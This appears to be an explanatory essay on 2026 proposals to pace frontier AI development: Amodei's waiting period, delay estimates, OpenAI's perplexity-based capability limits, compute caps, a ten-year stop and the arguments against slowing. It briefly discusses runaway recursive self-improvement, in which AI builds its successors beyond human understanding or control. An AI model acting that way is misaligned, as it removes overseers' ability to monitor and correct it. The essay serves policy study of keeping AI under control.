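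### Asking for the means to slow down

In July 2026, shortly after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. They warned that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not ask for a pause.

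Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance, without necessarily stopping them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) defines it more precisely as moderating when AI above a specified capability level arrives in a given jurisdiction.

In effect, the signatories wanted to create an option to slow down later. They said that society may need more time, but that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone together. Winter and Bullock's argument for preparing to regulate also applies to pausing. Building the tools requires little sacrifice compared with a pause and commits nobody to using them, so even people who think a pause is unnecessary today could support it. They might still worry that governments would use the tools too readily, and one signatory, Ilya Sutskever, who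 runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) reports that critics quickly complained of regulatory capture and naivety about China, and objected that the companies were asking Washington to stop work they could stop themselves. The last objection has some force against the senior signatories, who run those companies. But a company that stops alone cannot make its rivals stop, and the statement was about pacing the whole industry.

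### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei set out a plan for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), the essay in which he announced Anthropic's delay. He rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, because its benefits are great, and because he thinks companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. The law he proposes would have five parts:

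- Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start to train it or use it internally.
- Government agencies, or organisations that they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
- The government could block the training or deployment of models that reached certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

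The waiting period is the most original part. It is meant to prevent a runaway form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. AI already does part of this work. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026. Amodei suggests an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version voluntarily.

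Developers could keep working with their older models during the wait, so each new generation would be delayed by much less than the full waiting period. Suppose the next model takes 100 days to build with the old model's help and 80 days with the new one's. During a 75-day wait, the developer does work that would have taken 60 days with the new model, so it loses 15 days. If the new model would have doubled the speed of research, the developer would lose 37.5 days. A fixed waiting period therefore slows progress most when AI is speeding up research most, and officials don't have to measure the acceleration.

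### How much delay the measures would buy

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates these delays using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. The table shows how much later two milestones would arrive.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Wait of 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
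| Wait of 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

In the model, Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay postpones the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. The effect is small partly because the delay happens once, while a waiting period would recur with every improvement. Anthropic is also continuing the rest of its research. Its staff and existing models can keep running experiments and improving methods for use when pretraining begins. A waiting period would slow that research directly by denying researchers the best available AI assistant.

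Lifland describes the waiting-period estimates as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions. He also calls it generous to assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's wait would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid it by releasing many small upgrades. However, Lifland thinks the forecasting model behind all these figures slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Its builders expect AI to automate AI research soon. If AI helps research less than they expect, a waiting period would cause less delay, but it would also be less necessary.

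The estimates suggest that Amodei's proposal would gain much less time than he wanted. In September he hoped for an extra year or two, but the waiting period he proposed in November would add only about two months before AI research is fully automated. Suppose, as in some of the earlier launch calculations, that safety work cuts the remaining risk of catastrophe by 39 per cent a year. Two more months would then cut it by about 8 per cent, and a year and a half by about 53 per cent. If the work cut the risk at a rate of 99 per cent a year, as Bostrom hopes it might for a short time once the dangerous system exists, two months would cut it by 57 per cent. The modest delay therefore makes most sense if developers save it for the end, as a way to be "slow to berth".

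The length of the delay also doesn't fully measure the effect of Anthropic's pause. The company wanted protections in place before the next model's weights existed, since nobody can recall a stolen copy. If Anthropic finishes that work in January, the pause will have reduced the risk of theft even if advanced AI arrives on the same day as it would have without the pause.

### Limits tied to capability

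Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned superintelligence if it were vastly beyond their understanding. They therefore propose limiting how far AI may surpass people, and raising the limits as safety techniques and human abilities improve. A developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. For the first, it would have to show that people can still monitor what the model does.

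To measure capability, they suggest perplexity, alongside other evaluations. A model reads a text of N pieces and gives each piece that actually comes next a probability pᵢ. Its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ).

Lower perplexity means better prediction. A model has a perplexity of 10 if it gives every correct piece a probability of one tenth, and 5 if it gives each a probability of one fifth.

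In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, groups failed to hold back when nobody knew where the danger began. Developers don't know that either, but with a common measure they could agree to stop at a particular score. Perplexity may be too narrow a measure. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, who set out the idea on 22 November, admits that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's own scores, because they come from its internal code. Altman and Brockman also leave open where the first limit should be, who would enforce it and what would happen to a company that broke it.

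Amodei and OpenAI both want developers to demonstrate safety before they pass certain thresholds, but they disagree about who should decide. Amodei wants legislation, while Altman and Brockman rely on standards shared among developers. Koh and Sanguanmoo's theorems about speed limits assume a regulator who can measure a technology's scale and enforce a cap, so the theorems don't support either plan until someone can do both.

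### Caps on computing power and a ten-year stop

Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research and development than judge each model's safety. Officials can count chips without settling whether a system is safe. Caputo (2025) explains that when companies improved their models mainly by scaling up pretraining, regulators could follow progress by tracking chips and energy use, and could roughly predict what a training run would produce. Chips and energy use become a less reliable guide when progress comes from later stages of training or better algorithms. A cap on all research computing would cover more of these sources of progress than a cap on pretraining, but it would also slow safety research unless the rules exempted it.

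His larger disagreement with Amodei is about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, and so will probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

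A more drastic proposal, from October 2026, combines a ten-year stop to AI development with inference-only chips, which can run finished AI models but cannot train new ones. People could keep using the AI they already have, so they would lose less than under a ban on AI. Governments might also find it easier to check what a chip can do than what a company intends. But specialised hardware would make the stop harder to reverse. If researchers found after three years that the danger was small, manufacturers would still have to produce a new stock of training chips before development could resume.

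### The case against slowing down

Advocates of pacing often acknowledge the harm delay could do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would prevent all of the world's roughly 170,000 daily deaths as soon as it arrived, about 10 million people would die because of a two-month delay and about 620 million because of a ten-year one. To save as many people now alive as it lost, the two-month delay would have to lower the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by about an eighth of a percentage point, and the ten-year delay by about 7.5 points. These are upper limits, because no AI could prevent every death at once. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' study put the risk at 0.12 per cent, so at the upper limit even a two-month delay would have to remove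 almost all of that risk to be worthwhile. The concerned group put it at 20 per cent, which could justify a delay of years if researchers used the time well.

Foreign rivals limit how long any one country can wait. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay would use up about an eighth to a quarter of that lead, if nothing else changes. He would protect the lead by restricting sales of advanced chips to China. Chinese leaders have reason to distrust a slowdown that comes with such restrictions. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto, 2026) reports that China dismissed the September essay as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run *Global Times* called it an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two governments have since agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, a much smaller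 step than agreeing on a common limit.

The American government has not been keen to slow down either. President Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that month he and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors but has no legal force. Officials do seem willing to intervene in particular cases. *AI #173* (2026), a newsletter, reports that the White House paused one AI deployment earlier in the year. But companies may not be able to coordinate much further without official support. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination between them are legally difficult.

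Pacing might also protect the leading companies from competition, though this depends on the rule. Compulsory tests, audits and resident evaluators cost a small company proportionately more than a large one. A limit on capability has the opposite effect at first, because it stops the leaders before anyone else and lets followers catch up. The risk of entrenchment is greatest if the leaders write the standard themselves, choosing the measure, setting the thresholds and deciding what counts as a sufficient safeguard.

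Amodei's thresholds and OpenAI's both depend on someone being able to tell when a model is safe enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), supports most of Amodei's proposals but doubts that risk reports and audits would be effective, since a company that wanted to game them probably could. He adds that companies have not given resident evaluators the full access they were promised, in order to protect trade secrets. He also says that Amodei's essay does not explain why Amodei believes Anthropic can build powerful AI safely, or would notice in time if it could not.

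Lifland thinks that, given the present state of risk assessment, judgments about which models to block will inevitably be contested, but would still rather have the government make them than the companies. People who oppose any slowdown could argue that if nobody can define "safe enough", a temporary block has no clear end point, and officials who fear blame for an accident may never lift it. A waiting period avoids that problem by ending on a fixed date, but it ends whether or not anyone has shown that the model is safe.
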